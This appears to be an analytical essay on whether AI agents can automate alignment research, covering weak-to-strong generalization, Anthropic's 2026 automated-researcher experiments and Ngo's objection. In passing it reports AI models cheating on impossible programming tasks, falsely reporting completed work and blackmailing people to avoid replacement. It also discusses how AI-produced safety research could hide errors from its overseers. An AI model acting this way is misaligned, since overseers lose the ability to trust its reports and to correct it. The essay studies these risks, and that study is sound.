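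The team's best-known result came that December. If people are going to supervise systems smarter than themselves, a strong model has to learn from a weak teacher without copying the teacher's mistakes. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on the labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5. It did much better than its teacher, but worse than it could have done with correct labels. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization.

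Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the launch, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the promised share.

Superalignment therefore counts as stalled. The team's end is almost no evidence against the idea, because a four-year plan that loses its leaders and its team in the first year would fail even if it were sound. It is better evidence about how reliably a company will keep a promise to devote computing power to safety.

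### What AI researchers have done since

Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on the same plan. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that Claude took over much of his colleagues' routine work during 2025. By the end of the year it was writing almost all their research code, running standard experiments mostly unaided and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep AI tools. That implies the tools made each remaining person at least 11% to 33% more productive, which is useful but far less than an automated researcher would contribute.

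In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the Superalignment team's problem to nine Claude agents. They measured success with a score from the 2023 work:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Here the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

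The contest favored the agents, which put in far more hours, were free to invent methods, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them pick out lucky runs. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. The team suspects it set the method up badly.

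A broader experiment followed in August, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and paired each with a small open model that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one graphics processor and shared what they found. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

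The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect behaviour, depending on the problem. Their best methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop them, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for the human ideas, but adds that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

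The check on general abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but these methods passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

One of the August experiments was close to a small-scale run of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for this same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

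### Which record applies

The plan belongs to a class with no complete successes if it is counted as an alignment proposal, but to one with a better record if it is counted as a plan to automate research. For example, in the 1960s researchers at Stanford began building DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that proposed and tested hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. One could also group the plan with the recent AI proofs in mathematics, which have the most impressive record of the three classes.

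In chemistry, genetics and mathematics, people could check the answers. King's team repeated Adam's key experiments by hand, and a computer can check a formal proof. Bowkis and colleagues call work "crisp" when it has clear standards of success and "fuzzy" when it doesn't. Alignment research includes both. Proving a theorem about debate is crisp, so the record in mathematics is a fair guide to whether AI can do it. Deciding whether the combined evidence shows that a new model is safe to deploy is fuzzy, and people's judgement of such questions may be systematically wrong.

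The plan succeeds only if both kinds of work do, so excellent theorems can't make up for a bad decision about deployment. Its starting probability should therefore come from the record of alignment proposals. In the models of that record, the next proposal after ten failures had about a 2% to 10% chance of success, depending on the assumed cause of those failures.

### What more researchers would fix

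Some earlier proposals stalled partly because few people worked on them, and AI agents could remove that obstacle. The agents in the April experiment cost about $22 an hour. The middle estimate of all the alignment work done since 2001 is 10,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours per person-year, the same amount of agent time would cost about $440 million, which a large AI company could afford. The comparison holds only if an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a researcher's, which is plausible only for problems where agents can score their own attempts.

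Under this plan, developers still lack a reliable way to tell whether alignment work is correct. They can't test whether a very capable model is safe by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these show. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning and deliberately avoided this difficulty. They chose problems on which they could use a benchmark, rather than a person's judgment, to tell whether a method worked.

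Combining results is also difficult. Suppose AI researchers produce ten papers, each twice as likely to exist if the next model is safe as if it is not. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers raise the probability that the model is safe to 99.9%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would raise the probability only to 67%. The overall conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even if every paper is sound.

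Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them harder to catch. Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, while rival human groups often correct each other. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file containing a test for scheming "scheming_test", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

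Nobody has yet tested these arguments by comparing how many AI errors and human errors get past reviewers in alignment research. There is some evidence that AI is unreliable when a task can't be done honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples.

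### Whether conditions have changed

The models of 2023 couldn't have run a research project for days, so Superalignment would have failed then even if the idea was sound. The same may be true of amplification. Conditions have since changed for proposals that lacked labour. Wen and colleagues tested this change quite directly, much as Cireșan did with neural networks. They kept the 2023 problem and its measure of success, replaced the human researchers with agents, and got a far better score.

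The contest on eliciting latent knowledge drew many entries, but none could guarantee that a system's reports match its latent knowledge. A thousand times as many entries wouldn't help if they all had the same gap. AI systems doing alignment research might find a way to close it, but someone would then have to judge whether it worked. The most promising approach is to replace this vague question with a precise one, such as whether a training method can ever reward a certain kind of lie. A computer could check a proof that it can't, but people would still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions hold for real models.

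Some researchers who favour automation doubt it will arrive soon enough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit Sequent because they think "alignment is not on track". Its announcement, read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls automated alignment "possible, if not necessarily in time".

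### Updating on the results

Suppose somebody devises a test that 75% of workable plans and 15% of unworkable ones would pass. Passing it has a likelihood ratio of 5. Someone who initially gives a plan a 2% chance of working has odds of 1 to 49, which become 5 to 49, or about 9%, if the plan passes. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or about 36%. After seeing the same evidence, the first person still thinks the plan is unlikely to work, while the second thinks it has a reasonable chance.

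The 2026 results wouldn't be very surprising even if the plan were going to fail later. Capable agents with a clear score and hundreds of attempts can usually raise the score, whether or not anyone can trust them on questions that have no score. If the chance of results like these was 95% for a workable plan and 90% for an unworkable one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. The pessimist then moves from 2% to 2.1%, and the optimist from 10% to 10.5%.

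This understates how much the results should matter to anyone who used to doubt that AI could do alignment research at all. Suppose the optimist's 10% came from multiplying a 50% chance that agents could do the measurable part by a 20% chance that the rest would work if they could. If the experiments raise the first figure to 95%, the plan's chance rises to 19%. For a pessimist who used 4% instead of 20%, it rises from 2% to 3.8%. More results of the same kind could then raise these estimates very little, because even certainty about the measurable part would only bring them to 20% and 4%.

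Multiplying the ratios from the April and August experiments as if they were independent would also be a mistake. Both experiments used Claude agents, took place at Anthropic and chose problems with clear scores, so a hidden weakness in one could easily affect the other. This is a small example of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues expect in safety assessments.

A more informative test would use questions whose answers the supervisors can't judge but someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two versions. Non-experts could use an oversight method to supervise an AI on a specialist task, and experts could then check the outcome. Or AI agents could work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the agents can't have seen the answers. An unworkable plan would be much less likely to pass either test than to improve a benchmark. But passing wouldn't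 show that the method works on a system more capable than every available expert.

### The case for going ahead, and Ngo's objection

Leike argues that people only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust more than themselves to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They can read and understand the model's work because alignment research is their own field. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing detailed marking criteria and improving them until they are hard to game. Researchers could also let models try many ideas, then have them repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

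He also points to the record of recent models. During 2025, newer versions of Claude behaved much better in audits, and simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one worrying group of behaviours, which included blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. But he admits that his team spent much of the year on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and that he doesn't really know why. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still understand what models write.

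A commenter on Leike's essay replies that science corrects itself because independent people make different mistakes, while copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If so, repeating an experiment ten times with the same model protects against chance errors but not against a misjudgement the copies share. The commenter adds that even routine programming involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot, so researchers can't separate out the work that needs judgement and check only that. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though many are trained on similar data.

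In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at AI research in general. He thinks the plan will speed up AI self-improvement much more than its supporters expect. He says that if companies had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models in the process.

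Ngo's precedent is RLHF, which its inventors saw as a step towards better oversight but which also helped turn language models into products. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". ChatGPT then drew many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano disputes this history and thinks that ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo replies that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF, behaved erratically. One chatbot is weak evidence, but Ngo's argument requires only that RLHF made the products better sooner, not that it was indispensable.

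The August experiment supports his point about similarity. Its agents search the literature, propose a training method, run it and keep whatever raises the score. Much the same system would do capabilities research if a programming benchmark replaced the deception benchmarks, and Anthropic has published the code. Supporters can answer that companies are automating capabilities research anyway, so holding back would only leave safety work further behind. Ngo distrusts this kind of answer because safety-minded researchers at rival companies can all use it to justify racing one another.

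Ngo's objection also relies on a track record, but the record is of what institutions do with alignment research, not of whether the methods work. The objection could be right even if the plan had a 36% chance of success.

Leike's admission about 2025 is a starting point for testing the two views. If AI systems doing alignment research begin to make clear progress on hard fuzzy tasks, as judged by outside experts, that would support his view. If alignment scores keep rising but performance on those tasks doesn't improve, Ngo's account would look more plausible, because RLHF followed the same pattern.

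Companies could also publish how much of their agents' computing time goes to alignment and how much to capabilities. Outsiders could at least ask about OpenAI's 20% figure. A large and growing share for alignment would be hard to reconcile with Ngo's prediction.

The safety assessments would also be informative. If AI researchers sometimes conclude that a new model isn't safe enough and the company delays it as a result, the research is doing something a product team wouldn't do on its own. If every assessment supports release on the planned date, outsiders can't tell whether the models were safe or the assessors were lenient. Faster research and higher benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, because Leike and Ngo both expect them.
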